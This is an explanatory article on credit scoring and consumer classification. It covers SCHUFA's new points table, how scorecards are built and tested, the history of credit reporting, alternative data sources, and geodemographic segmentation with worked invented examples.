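# How companies and governments score and classify people

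## What does it mean to score or classify a person?

Banks, shops, landlords, insurers and public authorities regularly decide how to treat people they have never met. Many of them rely on a computer-generated summary of records, such as a number for the chance that a loan will go unpaid or a label for a household's way of life. The practice developed around credit. SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments and sells reports and scores based on them. According to the consumer guide *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), it holds data on about 68 million people, which about 11,000 firms can query. A poor SCHUFA rating can prevent someone from getting a loan, a flat or a phone contract, or mean they have to pay in advance for goods they order.

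### Scores, segments and lists

A score is a number or rank that a system gives a person to sum up a prediction or judgement about them. SCHUFA's newest score runs from 100 to 999, and higher is better. Because a score ranks people, its users can set a cutoff anywhere on the scale. A segment is a labelled group of people or households that a company treats as alike, such as "young renters in large cities". Segments don't have to be ranked from best to worst, and a travel agent and a pension provider may want different ones. A person is either on a list or not. Examples include sanctions lists and public directories of debtors, and SCHUFA draws on both.

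Real systems mix these forms. If a person has an open payment default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the enquiring firm only that a default exists, Jäger explains. Usage also varies, and the European Commission's guidelines on the EU ban on social scoring count a label as a score, as the law firm Freshfields points out.

A classification can express a prediction or a judgement. Saying that someone will default within a year is a prediction, which anyone with the payment records can check a year later. Calling someone trustworthy is a judgement that no later record can settle, because it depends on what one thinks trustworthiness requires. People who use scores can easily confuse the two. A landlord who asks for a credit score wants to know whether the rent will arrive, but may well read a low score as a judgement of the applicant's character. EU data protection law covers both under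 the term "profiling", which it defines as any automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) quotes this definition in a case about SCHUFA.

Companies also predict behavior other than default. In *Datenschutzrechtliche Anforderungen an Verbraucher-Kredit-Scoring*, Weichert (2005), then data protection commissioner of the German state of Schleswig-Holstein, describes forecasts of who will respond to an advertisement and who is likely to sign a contract.

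### From record to treatment

Suppose Lena, a 24-year-old, orders a refrigerator from an online shop and asks to pay in twelve instalments. She moved for a job five months ago, has opened two bank accounts this year and has never missed a bill.

The chain starts with records that Lena did not send. Her bank reported the accounts to a credit bureau, which also knows her address. The firms that use SCHUFA's data also supply data to it, which SCHUFA calls reciprocity. SCHUFA does not need the consent of the people concerned. In other kinds of scoring, the records may come from a data broker, a company that gathers personal data from many sources and sells it, usually without dealing with the people the data describes.

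The bureau then turns the records into attributes, which are facts in a fixed form that a formula can use, such as "less than seven months at current address" or "two new accounts in twelve months". This step leaves out a good deal, including Lena's reason for moving. Jäger notes that frequent moves for study or work lower a SCHUFA score even when the payment history is spotless. Someone with hardly any records has a thin file, a credit record with too little history to support a reliable score.

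The next step is the model, a rule that converts attributes into a predicted risk. Statisticians fit it to data on earlier customers whose behaviour they already know. It is often a scorecard, a table of points for each attribute. According to the CJEU, scoring assumes that a person assigned to a group with comparable characteristics can be expected to behave as the group has behaved. Lena's score therefore describes people who resemble her on the attributes in the file, and it can be accurate for them while giving the shop very little information about her. Weichert pointed out that conclusions from other people's contracts may not do justice to the person in question, but also that a common yardstick can restrain a loan officer's subjective impressions.

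Say the bureau sends the shop a score of 560. The shop's managers have set their cut-off, the score at which the treatment of a person changes, at 600. So the shop refuses to let Lena pay in instalments and offers her the refrigerator if she pays in advance. Another shop with a cut-off of 500 would have agreed to instalments. A bank might have ignored the bureau's score and calculated its own, or looked at her income as well.

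When several organizations contribute to a result, it can be hard to find one that will explain it. In the case before the CJEU, a lender had refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the attributes it used and their weights as a trade secret, adding that its business partners made the actual decisions. The German court that heard her appeal noted that if only the lender "decided", SCHUFA did not have to give her an explanation of the logic, and the lender could not give one because it did not have the information. The court also observed that the score normally determines whether and how the lender will contract with someone.

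### Counting the errors

The shop could test how good a score is by giving credit to 1,000 applicants, whatever their scores, and waiting a year. The figures are invented.

| Score | Applicants | Predicted risk | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 and above | 400 | 2% | 8 | 392 |
| 600–699 | 250 | 6% | 15 | 235 |
| 500–599 | 200 | 16% | 32 | 168 |
| Below 500 | 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |
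| All | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |

The base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted event happens, is 10%. The model is also well calibrated. People with a predicted risk of 16% default 16% of the time, and the other predictions in the table match the outcomes too. But calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gave every applicant a risk of 10% would also be well calibrated and would be useless for choosing between them.

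Statisticians use the AUC ("area under the curve") to measure how well a model ranks people by risk. It is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the event above a random person who does not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In this example, the model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer about 78% of the time, counting a tie within a band as half, so the AUC is 0.78. If the bureau doubled every predicted risk, the AUC would stay the same because the order would not change, but the calibration would be much worse.

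If the shop applies a cut-off of 500, it turns away 150 people, of whom 45 would have defaulted and 105 would have paid. The 105 are false positives, people flagged as a risk for whom the predicted event does not happen. The 55 accepted customers who default are false negatives. Raising the cut-off to 600 reduces the false negatives to 23 but increases the false positives to 273. Because Lena's band contains both people who would pay and people who would default, and the shop can only accept or refuse the whole band, moving the cut-off trades one error for the other. Only a model that separates the two groups better can reduce both errors.

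The model cannot determine where to draw the line, because that depends on gains and losses as well as risk. If each default loses the shop €600 and each repaid sale earns €100, the band from 500 to 599 loses €19,200 and earns €16,800, so the shop does better refusing it. If each repaid sale earns €120 instead, the band earns €20,160 and Lena gets her refrigerator, though nobody's risk has changed. Neither calculation includes what Lena loses if she is refused.

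The base rate matters just as much. Suppose a benefits office has a model that performs like the shop's with its cut-off at 500, flagging 45% of cheats and about 12% of honest claimants. If 1% of claimants cheat, then out of 10,000 claimants the office flags 45 cheats and 1,155 honest people. Fewer than 4 in 100 of the people it flags have cheated, whereas 30 in 100 of the people flagged in the shop would have defaulted.

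A proxy is a permitted piece of data that carries information about a trait that may not be used, as a postcode can about ethnicity. If people of different ethnic groups live in different streets, a score can still reflect ethnicity after it has been deleted from the file. Weichert described the reverse case, in which nationality stands in for income. Nationality may look statistically relevant to repayment merely because most borrowers of a certain nationality fall into a certain income range. Nationality itself does not explain repayment, and he argued that lenders should not use it.

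### From character reports to statistics

In the early nineteenth century, American wholesalers judged distant shopkeepers by word of mouth and letters of recommendation. The letters were easy to get, and the New York silk merchant Lewis Tappan lost a lot of money by trusting them. In 1841, after a financial panic had nearly bankrupted him, Tappan opened the Mercantile Agency, whose workings Lauer (2008) reconstructs in *The Good Consumer*. Local correspondents, mostly lawyers, reported on traders in their area in return for debt-collection work. The agency had just over 300 correspondents in 1844 and more than 10,000 by the early 1870s. Clerks copied the reports into ledgers and at first only read summaries aloud to subscribers, who could not take a copy.

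The reports covered character as much as money. An entry from 1852 describes a New York shoe dealer as hard-working, prudent and free of debt. Creditors later sorted such remarks under the "three C's": character, capacity (experience and past success) and capital. Drinking, gambling and the state of a man's marriage counted as evidence. Organisations that reported on ordinary customers began to appear in 1870, and as late as 1951 an American trade manual ranked character first. Lauer concludes that financial identity is a form of moral identity, even in systems presented as neutral arithmetic. His sources, mainly the people who ran the business, are good evidence of what credit men thought they were measuring, but he does not examine whether the reports predicted repayment.

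SCHUFA began in 1927 with purchases much like Lena's. By SCHUFA's own account, Berlin's electricity company wanted to sell more electrical appliances, and its meter readers already knew who paid on time. The company and local retailers set up a list of reliable payers that shops could check before agreeing to instalments, and the meter readers collected the instalments along with the electricity bill. Two years later SCHUFA had 1.5 million index cards, according to the entry *SCHUFA Holding AG* in Wiesbaden's city encyclopedia.

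The statistical study of credit began in the 1940s. Durand divided about 7,200 loans from 37 American lenders into good and bad to see how the borrowers differed (*Scope and Purpose of the Study*, 1941). In *Summary of Findings* (1941), he reported that long employment and a bank account were more common among the good loans. Women were better risks than men, which puzzled several credit executives. Income made no difference in most of the cash-loan samples, perhaps because lenders had already rejected the very poor. Because the loans had all been approved, the results could help a lender refuse more people, but not find the good payers among those it had always turned away. Durand suggested that a lender might have to make experimental loans to find them.

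Durand could not get usable data on moral character or past payment, both of which lenders prized. The first formulae therefore left out character, though no one had tested whether it was useful. He thought the formulae would interest students of statistics more than practical lenders.

Poon (2007) writes in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit* that it is unclear whether they influenced practice at all. Some firms developed their own systems. At the Chicago mail-order house Spiegel's, teams of women reportedly scored applicants in the 1950s with punch cards and 42-pound calculators. The method spread largely through Fair, Isaac & Company, which two operations researchers, William Fair and Earl Isaac, founded in California in 1956. They wrote to fifty large lenders and got one reply, from American Investment of St. Louis. By 1958 they had installed the first commercial scorecards there.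 The lender's clerks had no calculators, so the scorecards could require only addition.

Each of these scorecards fitted one lender's customers. The company, now called FICO, did not release a general score that any lender could buy until 1989, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms and how they became the lender standard*. Classification also spread beyond credit. In the 1970s, analysts in Britain and the United States began to use census figures to sort neighbourhoods into types. Data brokers later added purchases and much else, and from the 1990s online marketplaces let buyers and sellers rate each other.

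### The kinds of scoring in use

Credit scoring estimates whether a borrower will repay. Marketers group people into lifestyle segments, based on addresses and purchases, to decide whom to approach and with what offer. Personality scoring infers traits such as extraversion from behaviour, for example what someone "likes" online. Platforms, shops and insurers keep commercial reputation scores, which rate how honest or profitable a customer is. In state reputation systems, of which China's social credit system is the most famous, authorities reward or penalise people based on records of their conduct. State risk scoring helps officials choose whom to investigate, for instance over suspected benefit fraud.

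## How is a credit score built?

SCHUFA introduced a new scorecard in March 2026 and publishes its points, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. Building a small scorecard by hand, here with invented figures, makes the points easier to understand.

### From past borrowers to points

Suppose an online shop builds a score using 10,000 customers who bought on instalments in January 2024. For each customer, it records what was in their file on the day of purchase and whether they kept up their payments over the following twelve months. The model has to predict those payments using only the information from the day of purchase. A customer who stops paying in June may move house in July, and a model that used the July move would do far better in testing than in use, because the move hasn't happened yet when the shop decides in January whether to offer credit.

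Credit bureaus need old records to test their calculations. According to a report summarised in ntv's *Schufa speichert Daten offenbar länger als bisher bekannt* (2026), SCHUFA uses old consumer data for this and also passes the data on to firms without the knowledge of the people concerned.

The shop then has to define a default. Many lenders count a payment as a default once it is 90 days overdue. Firms can report an undisputed debt to SCHUFA as a payment default if they have sent at least two written reminders, the first at least four weeks earlier, and warned the customer of the report. If the shop counts every payment that is a week late, the model will mostly learn to identify forgetful people. Waiting for a court judgment will leave few defaults for the model to learn from. In this example, 9,000 customers repay and 1,000 default.

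Next, the shop divides each attribute into bands. For time at the current address, the result might look like this:

| Time at address | Repaid | Defaulted | Default rate | Weight of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1,350 | 300 | 18.2% | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 to under 5 years | 2,700 | 350 | 11.5% | −0.15 | 33 |
| 5 to under 15 years | 2,700 | 220 | 7.5% | 0.31 | 61 |
| 15 years or more | 2,250 | 130 | 5.5% | 0.65 | 82 |

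Bands can capture a risk that falls quickly at first and then levels off, which a single straight line cannot. People who lack the attribute can also have their own band. For example, someone without a credit card has no "age of oldest card", but can go in a "no card" band.

The weight of evidence measures how strongly a band points towards repayment or default:

weight of evidence = ln (share of all repayers who are in the band ÷ share of all defaulters who are in the band)

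A band's weight of evidence is the natural logarithm (ln) of the share of repayers in the band divided by the share of defaulters in it. For example, 15% of repayers and 30% of defaulters had lived at their address for less than a year, so that band's weight of evidence is ln(0.15 ÷ 0.30), or −0.69. A band containing the same share of each group would get zero. The calculation does not account for why new arrivals default more often.

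The shop can't simply add up these weights for all its attributes, because it would count some of the evidence twice. People who have just moved often have new bank accounts too. A logistic regression deals with the overlap by fitting all the attributes together:

ln (odds) = a + b₁ × WoE₁ + b₂ × WoE₂ + …

The odds are the number of repayers for each defaulter, so a default risk of 10% means odds of 9 to 1. WoE₁ is the weight of evidence for the applicant's band on the first attribute, WoE₂ for the band on the second, and so on. A computer finds the values of a and the b's that make the observed repayments and defaults most probable. If time at address were the only attribute, its b would be 1. Suppose it drops to 0.7 when the age of the bank account is added to the model.

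The last step turns log-odds, which few people can read, into points. The shop makes two arbitrary choices. It decides that 600 points will stand for odds of 10 to 1, and that every 60 points will double the odds. Statisticians call the second number the "points to double the odds", or PDO. The formula is then:

score = offset + factor × ln (odds)

factor = PDO ÷ ln 2 = 60 ÷ 0.693 = 86.56

offset = 600 − 86.56 × ln 10 = 400.7

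An applicant with a predicted risk of 5% has odds of 19 to 1. The logarithm of 19 is 2.944, so the score is 400.7 + 86.56 × 2.944, or about 656. The formula can also convert a score back into a risk. Lena, the refrigerator customer, has 560 points, which correspond to odds of 6.3 to 1 and a risk of just under 14%.

To get the points for a band, the shop multiplies the factor by b and by the weight of evidence. For people who have been at their address for less than a year, that is 86.56 × 0.7 × −0.69, or −42. To avoid negative points, the shop adds 42 to every band of the attribute and subtracts 42 from the constant. This gives the last column of the table.

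The shop now tests the scorecard on customers from a later period, whose data wasn't used to build it, and checks the AUC and the calibration. This is a harder test than using a random part of the original 10,000 customers, because habits change. SCHUFA gives changing habits as one reason for replacing its previous generation of scores, which dated from 2016. Since then, small loans had become more common and more people were using comparison sites.

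Finally, the shop sets its cut-off. It still loses €600 per default and earns €100 per repaid sale, so it breaks even at odds of 6 to 1, which correspond to 556 points. Lena, with 560 points, now narrowly qualifies because the shop no longer has to treat everyone between 500 and 599 alike.

### The applicants who never got a loan

The shop had approved all 10,000 customers in its sample. It doesn't know whether the people it turned away would have paid, and this can badly distort the points.

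Suppose 1,000 people who have just moved apply for credit. Of these, 200 have savings, and 5% of them would default. The other 800 have none, and 25% would default. A careful clerk asks about savings and accepts only the 200, but never records the answers. A statistician who later opens the files finds 200 recent movers with 10 defaults and concludes that a recent move is not a sign of risk. If a scorecard based on this conclusion replaces the clerk and accepts all 1,000, the lender gets 210 defaults.

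The bias can also hurt applicants. If the clerk had refused almost everyone from one district on a hunch, the files would contain too few borrowers from there to prove the hunch wrong.

Durand's experimental loans, made to a random sample of people below the cut-off, are still the cleanest remedy, but the lender has to pay for the extra defaults. A cheaper option is to ask a credit bureau how the refused applicants repaid other lenders, though that leaves out anyone every lender refused. Statisticians also use "reject inference", which means estimating how the refused applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the data. Many versions assume that a refused applicant would have behaved like an accepted one with the same attributes, which is false in the clerk's case.

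### SCHUFA's points table

SCHUFA's new score has twelve criteria, and their maximum points add up to 999. The old score used about 100 criteria according to Hesse's *Neuer Schufa-Score* (2026), or about 250 individual data points according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*.

The table shows the points for two invented people who have never missed a payment. Petra, 54, has lived in her mortgaged house for 16 years and repaid a car loan last year. Jonas, 22, moved to another city three months ago. He opened a second current account there, signed an internet contract and, five weeks later, bought a desk on account. The bank and both companies made enquiries at SCHUFA.

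| Criterion | Possible points | Petra | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 (none) | 264 (none) |
| Account and card enquiries, last 12 months | 0–117 | 117 (none) | 82 (one) |
| Enquiries from outside banking, last 12 months | 0–99 | 99 (one) | 71 (two) |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 75 (16 years) | 0 (3 months) |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 74 (10 years) | 24 (no card) |
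| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 69 (over 20 years) | 23 (4 years) |
| New instalment loans, last 12 months | 0–66 | 66 (none) | 66 (none) |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 (no loan) | 61 (no loan) |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | 55 (yes) | 0 (no) |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 (yes) | 38 (yes) |
| Age of newest revolving credit | 0–36 | 36 (none) | 36 (none) |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | 19 (repaid) | 9 (never had one) |
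| **Total** | **100–999** | **973** | **674** |

Petra scores 299 points more than Jonas. Of these, 171 come from the three criteria that count years: time at the address, age of the bank contract and age of the card. Petra's mortgage and repaid loan account for another 65, and Jonas's enquiries for the remaining 63. None of the gap comes from unpaid bills. Young people are at a disadvantage because 244 of the 999 points reward the passage of time, and few 22-year-olds can have held a credit card for 15 years, although Jäger reports that SCHUFA says age plays no part in the new score.

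SCHUFA justifies the address criterion by saying that its statistics show people who have recently moved are more likely to have trouble paying. It justifies the mortgage points similarly, saying that people with mortgages default less often, partly because their bank has already examined their finances closely. A lender that uses the score is therefore relying partly on another lender's judgement.

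Suppose Petra forgets a phone bill, the company reports it as a default, and she then pays. On the day she pays, she has 100 points for payment defaults instead of 264, and her score is 809, or lower if a debt collector has made an enquiry. She is still 135 points ahead of Jonas and in the top class, which starts at 776 according to Expatica. This ranking may be correct, because homeowners who once forgot a bill may well default less often than young people who have just moved. Checking it would require knowing how often each group defaults, which the points don't show.

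Some of the bands have odd effects. A person without a credit card gets 24 points, while SCHUFA gives a new cardholder none for the first six months, 14 after that and 23 after a year. According to SCHUFA's published points, the application also counts as an enquiry, which takes away 35 points if it is the only one that year. Someone who gets a first card can therefore lose 59 points at once. Having no bank contract earns 18 points, more than a contract earns in its first year, because SCHUFA sees no risk of an overdraft where there is no account. This is not strange to a statistician, because "none" is a band with its own default rate.

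Jonas can catch up fairly quickly. If he stays at the same address and applies for nothing for a year, he would gain 63 points because his enquiries would no longer count, and at least 6 more for his time at the address. His score would then be at least 743. Moving again would reset his address points to zero.

### Complaints about the new score

SCHUFA calls the score the world's first completely transparent one for credit checks, and says that consumers and companies now see the same number. It also says that people can work out the score from their own data without knowing any statistics, and the sums above support that. However, SCHUFA has dropped the percentages that accompanied its older scores, which it says it did for clarity. Jonas can find out that he has 674 points and where he lost the others, but to know what risk 674 points stand for, he would also need the equivalent of the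 shop's offset and PDO.

Complaints began soon after the new SCHUFA score launched. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), from vzbv, the federation of Germany's consumer advice centres, collects cases that people brought to the centres between March and May. The cases give a good idea of what people object to, but vzbv picked especially striking ones and warns that they don't show how common such problems are.

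Several people dropped overnight from one of SCHUFA's best ratings to a middling one, although nothing in their finances had changed. SCHUFA has said that old and new scores are not directly comparable, which helps to explain the sudden drops. One man with more than €300,000 in readily available funds and no debts got 695 points. SCHUFA doesn't know about such money, and none of the score's twelve criteria covers income or savings.

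Others objected to losing points for sensible behaviour, such as leaving a bank that charges high fees. One person asked what their flat had to do with their finances. A 22-year-old in Saxony complained that the score treats the normal circumstances of his age as risks, much as it does with Jonas. Vzbv argues that several such criteria can add up against young people without any visible increase in their risk of default. Its cases can't show whether that risk increases, since nobody followed these people to see whether they paid. According to Jäger, SCHUFA replied that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score and that a score can improve quickly.

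A few complaints were about administration. One man wanted SCHUFA to correct how long he had lived at his address, a detail worth up to 94 points. He says it would do so only if he paid for an official certificate of residence.

People also told the advice centres that they felt pressure to arrange their lives around the score. SCHUFA advises consumers to take out one large loan instead of several small ones, to choose financial products they can keep for a long time, and to submit applications close together, because it counts several enquiries within 28 days as one. This can create a problem for SCHUFA too, because an old bank account is a sign of stability as long as people keep accounts for their own reasons. If many people keep a bad account to raise their scores, the account's age will predict less.

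In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* raised a different objection, accusing SCHUFA of opacity. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), they found that banks can already buy a separate mortgage score with other attributes and weights, and that more special models are to follow. Business customers can also get summary data from a pool of up to 40 attributes, such as the number of a person's loans or the size of their leasing commitments. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the charge.

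IT Finanzmagazin, a trade publication that had welcomed the new score, criticizes SCHUFA for advertising full transparency while selling products that consumers couldn't see. It doesn't blame banks for wanting more than the new score, since a bank that judged a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan would be doing its job badly. The criticism of SCHUFA seems fair, because the published table can be entirely accurate and still not explain why a bank refused a mortgage.

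Many refusals don't yet involve the new score. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's client firms were due to use it in April 2026, and half by the end of the year. She expected banks to keep the older scores until 2028, though BBVA, a Spanish bank with German customers, says it has already switched. The older scores are much harder to check. *Schufa* (Schaaf, 2026) notes that since 20 November 2026 SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences a person's score most.

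### What American scores count

The two main American scores, FICO and VantageScore, run from 300 to 850. Their makers publish the rough weight of each factor but no table of points. FICO gives payment history 35%, the amounts a person owes 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. VantageScore 4.0 gives payment history 41%, the age and mix of accounts 20%, the share of credit limits in use 20%, recent credit 11%, balances 6% and available credit 2%.

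The American models differ from SCHUFA's twelve criteria mainly in how they treat debt. Someone who has used $4,500 of a $5,000 card limit counts as risky under both American models, even if every payment has arrived on time. SCHUFA's new score gives no points for how much of a limit a person uses. The American scores give no points for staying at the same address, so Jonas's move would not lower his score under either model.

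A person might not have a score. FICO requires a credit account at least six months old, and an ordinary current account doesn't count. VantageScore accepts shorter histories. Both companies have developed versions that follow balances over about two years, which distinguishes a borrower who is paying down a debt from one whose debt is growing. In 2025 FICO announced versions that include "buy now, pay later" loans, and the US housing regulator said that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for mortgages they sell to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed buyers that had long relied on FICO. Lenders use several versions at the same time, so an American can have many different scores on the same day.

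### Bank accounts, phones and web traces

A person with a thin file may still have plenty of other records. Bank account records are the closest to ordinary credit data. They show when wages arrive, whether the rent is paid on time and how often the balance falls to zero. FinRegLab, an American research organisation, tested such data from six non-bank lenders in *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019). Cash-flow measures generally predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores, and the two together often did better than either alone. Cash-flow data could help Jonas, who has four years of regular income and bills but has never had a loan. It doesn't help people who live on cash, and applicants must let the lender read a very revealing record.

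Some lenders have turned to data with no obvious link to money. Berg, Burg, Gombović and colleagues studied about 270,000 purchases at a German online furniture shop that let customers pay after delivery in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020). They recorded ten things that the shop's website picked up automatically, including device type, email provider, time of day and whether the customer typed in lower case. They then looked at which bills ended up with a debt collector.

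The credit bureau's score alone had an AUC of 0.683, the ten web traces had 0.696, and the two combined had 0.736. Since the combination clearly beat both, the web traces must contain information that the bureau lacks. The bureau had no score for about 6% of the purchases. For these customers, the traces alone had an AUC of 0.722, so the shop could rank them about as well as customers who had scores.

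This evidence comes from small purchases at one shop, which could see whether customers paid only if it had let them buy on account. Some of the traces also look like proxies for income. The difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median bureau score and those at the 80th percentile. People who learn that a typing habit affects their credit can also change that habit much more easily than their payment history.

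Phone records can help predict repayment where few people have a credit file. *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* (Björkegren and Grissen, 2020) matched call records from a South American phone company with the repayment of credit that the company had given its customers. The fifth of customers whom the model rated riskiest defaulted 2.8 times as often as the fifth it rated safest. Among people with thin credit files, the model predicted repayment better than models built on credit bureau data, and it worked about as well for people with no file.

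The case for using data from social networks is weaker. *Judging Borrowers by the Company They Keep* (Lin, Prabhala and Viswanathan, 2013) found that borrowers on the American lending site Prosper defaulted less if they had creditworthy friends there. But scoring people on their friendships penalizes those with poor friends and gives them a reason to drop those friends. In 2012 SCHUFA and the Hasso Plattner Institute, a German computer science institute, planned research on data from Facebook and other sites. The institute pulled out within days of a public outcry. EU consumer credit law now excludes social networks as a source for credit checks.

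The newest models don't use bands. A conventional scorecard might reduce a year of card payments to "average monthly spending". A transaction-sequence model processes each payment in order, with its amount, date and description, much as a language model processes words. It first learns patterns from huge numbers of payments, without data on who defaulted. Engineers then train it further on a specific task, which requires far fewer known outcomes.

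*E.T.-RNN* (Babaev, Savchenko, Tuzhilin and colleagues, 2019) applied an early version to loan applications at a large bank, where it beat models built on hand-made summaries of the same card payments. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti, McEver and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a larger model built at the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. It improved on the bank's existing methods without new sources of data, but the published tests were about recommending products rather than predicting default. Nubank later told investors that it was also using nuFormer to decide on higher credit card limits.

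For someone with a thin file, such a model can get more information from a few months of payments, but only if the payments went through the bank that runs it, so a new customer of that bank gains little. The model also has no table of points, so Jonas could not work out by hand where he lost 299 points.

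## How are addresses and purchases turned into lifestyle segments?

A marketer can classify a household from its address alone, because several companies have already sorted every street in the country into types. These geodemographic classifications group small areas or households by the characteristics of the people who live there. They work to the extent that people with similar incomes, ages and habits live near one another.

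### From deprived districts to mailing lists

In Britain the technique came out of research on poverty. Richard Webber, who later designed the country's two main commercial classifications, Acorn and Mosaic, published a study of Liverpool's neighbourhoods in 1975, using the 1971 census. *Cities and Context* (Singleton, 2014) says this research aimed to find a new way of directing relief money to deprived parts of the city. Webber agrees in *Designing geodemographic classifications to meet contemporary business needs* (2004), and finds it ironic that a tool for distinguishing between poor areas came to be used on rich people.

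The British Market Research Bureau paid £160 for the original classification. Its chief statistician, Ken Baker, wanted to check that a large consumer survey was recruiting the right proportions of people from high-rise flats, rural villages and other types of area. As an afterthought, he looked at whether people in different types of area also bought different things. They did, and the area types even separated readers of the *Guardian* from readers of the *Daily Telegraph*, who looked much alike by social grade. Baker presented the results in 1979. Webber moved to the data company CACI, which launched Acorn by the end of that year, Research Live recounts.

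In the United States, Jonathan Robbin, the founder of Claritas, developed a similar product called PRIZM after the 1970 census, according to McManus (2003). Companies at first used such systems to decide which homes to send leaflets to and where to open shops. By 2004, lenders and insurers were using neighbourhood types to help set credit limits, premiums and annuity rates, according to Webber.

### Sorting six neighbourhoods

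Suppose an analyst wants to sort six invented neighbourhoods into two types, using only two facts about each. The analyst must first choose which facts to use. Most facts used for this kind of sorting come from the census, but Webber points out that the British census has many questions about deprivation, such as overcrowding and unemployment, and few that help identify the very rich. Companies therefore add house prices and tax bands. Webber prefers facts that change slowly, such as the age of the housing, to last year's mail-order purchases.

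| Neighbourhood | Residents over 65 | Homes that are flats | Age, rescaled | Flats, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 80% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 13% | 64% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| C | 9% | 48% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 29% | 16% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 45% | 8% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| F | 37% | 0% | 0.8 | 0.0 |

To rescale a fact, the analyst subtracts its lowest value and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Without rescaling, the share of flats, which varies by 80 percentage points, would count for more than age, which varies by 40. The analyst can still give one fact more weight than another, but here both have a weight of 1.

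The usual way to form the groups is an algorithm called k-means, where k is the number of groups. It tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = sum of weight × (neighbourhood's value − average of its group)², over all neighbourhoods and all facts

A small total means the neighbourhoods in each group are alike. The algorithm starts with provisional centres, then repeatedly assigns every neighbourhood to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group.

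If it starts with A and B as the centres, A forms one group and the other five form the second, because C, D, E and F are all closer to B than to A. The centre of the second group then moves to 0.54 for age and 0.34 for flats, and the total is 1.06.

In the next round, B's squared distance is 0.08 from A and 0.33 from the new centre, so B joins A. C also joins A, because its squared distances are 0.17 from A and 0.26 from the new centre. A, B and C now form one group, centred at (0.1, 0.8), and D, E and F form the other, centred at (0.8, 0.1). The total squared distance from the centres has fallen to 0.20. A third round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

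Real classifications work the same way with dozens of facts and many thousands of areas, and their groups are rarely so clear. Different starting centres can lead to different groups, so analysts usually try many. The groups also depend on the area covered. When Singleton applied the same method and census variables to Liverpool alone instead of the whole United Kingdom, some places were grouped with different places.

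Companies can test their choice of weights on data they did not use to form the groups. Webber describes adding up lifestyle questionnaire answers from as many as a million people, then adjusting the weights until the types differed as much as possible in people's behaviour. For the Scottish version of Mosaic, this raised the improvement over the previous edition from 7.3% to 8.9%. He estimated that a classification loses about 1% of its predictive power each year as neighbourhoods change.

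The algorithm produces only averages, so a person has to name the groups. An analyst could call A, B and C "Bright Lights" or "Cramped Quarters" without changing the numbers. At Claritas in the 1970s, the marketing director, Robin Page, came up with "Money and Brains" and "Hardscrabble", according to McManus's article. He later named segments for several competitors. One advertising researcher quoted in the article says the nicknames save a lot of technical explanation. That is also a reason to be wary of them, because clients may remember the nickname and never see the averages.

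Next, the company attaches survey data. It looks up the type of area where each respondent lives and counts how many respondents in each type of area own a dog or read a certain newspaper, for example. If 12% of respondents in the first group buy oat milk and 6% do nationally, the group has an index of 200 for oat milk, where 100 is the national average. Finally, the company gives every postcode the code of its group, and clients can add the codes to their customer lists. Lena's code could have changed the day she moved for her job, because it depends on her postcode.

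### PRIZM Premier and an open alternative

Claritas's current product, PRIZM Premier, places every US household in one of 68 segments, according to Bentley Library's *Claritas PRIZM* (2025). The company ranks the segments by income, education, occupation and home value, starting with "Upper Crust". A PRIZM code can therefore roughly rank a household's wealth as well as describe its way of life.

Claritas also sorts the segments into 14 social groups, first by how built-up the surroundings are (urban, suburban, second city, or town and rural) and then by affluence. It separately sorts them into 11 lifestage groups by affluence, the householder's age and whether there are children at home. A wealthy retired couple and an equally wealthy young family in the same suburb would be in the same social group but different lifestage groups. A furniture shop may care more about the social group and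 a toy shop about the lifestage group.

Commercial suppliers rarely publish all their inputs, but Britain also has an open classification, the Output Area Classification. Singleton describes the version built from the 2011 census, which gives equal weight to 60 census variables. K-means clustering first divides the country's small census areas into 8 broad groups, then splits these into 26 and then 76. Anyone can download the data, repeat the calculation and find out why a street belongs to its type.

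Because of this openness, the classification contains no purchase data and becomes outdated as the census ages. Otley (2021) found that the 2011 version missed some patterns peculiar to Leeds, where the city council wanted to use such data to plan services. Although the method is published, labels such as "Hard-Pressed Living" and "Challenged Asian Terraces" are not neutral.

### From the street to the person

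The first classification for marketers to go beyond the census came from the Netherlands, where the government would not release census figures for small areas because of privacy concerns. In 1984 the mail-order company Wehkamp used its own files instead. It had dealt with more than half of Dutch consumers at some time, according to Webber, and could summarise their spending, use of credit and household composition by postcode. It also analysed surnames to estimate ethnicity.

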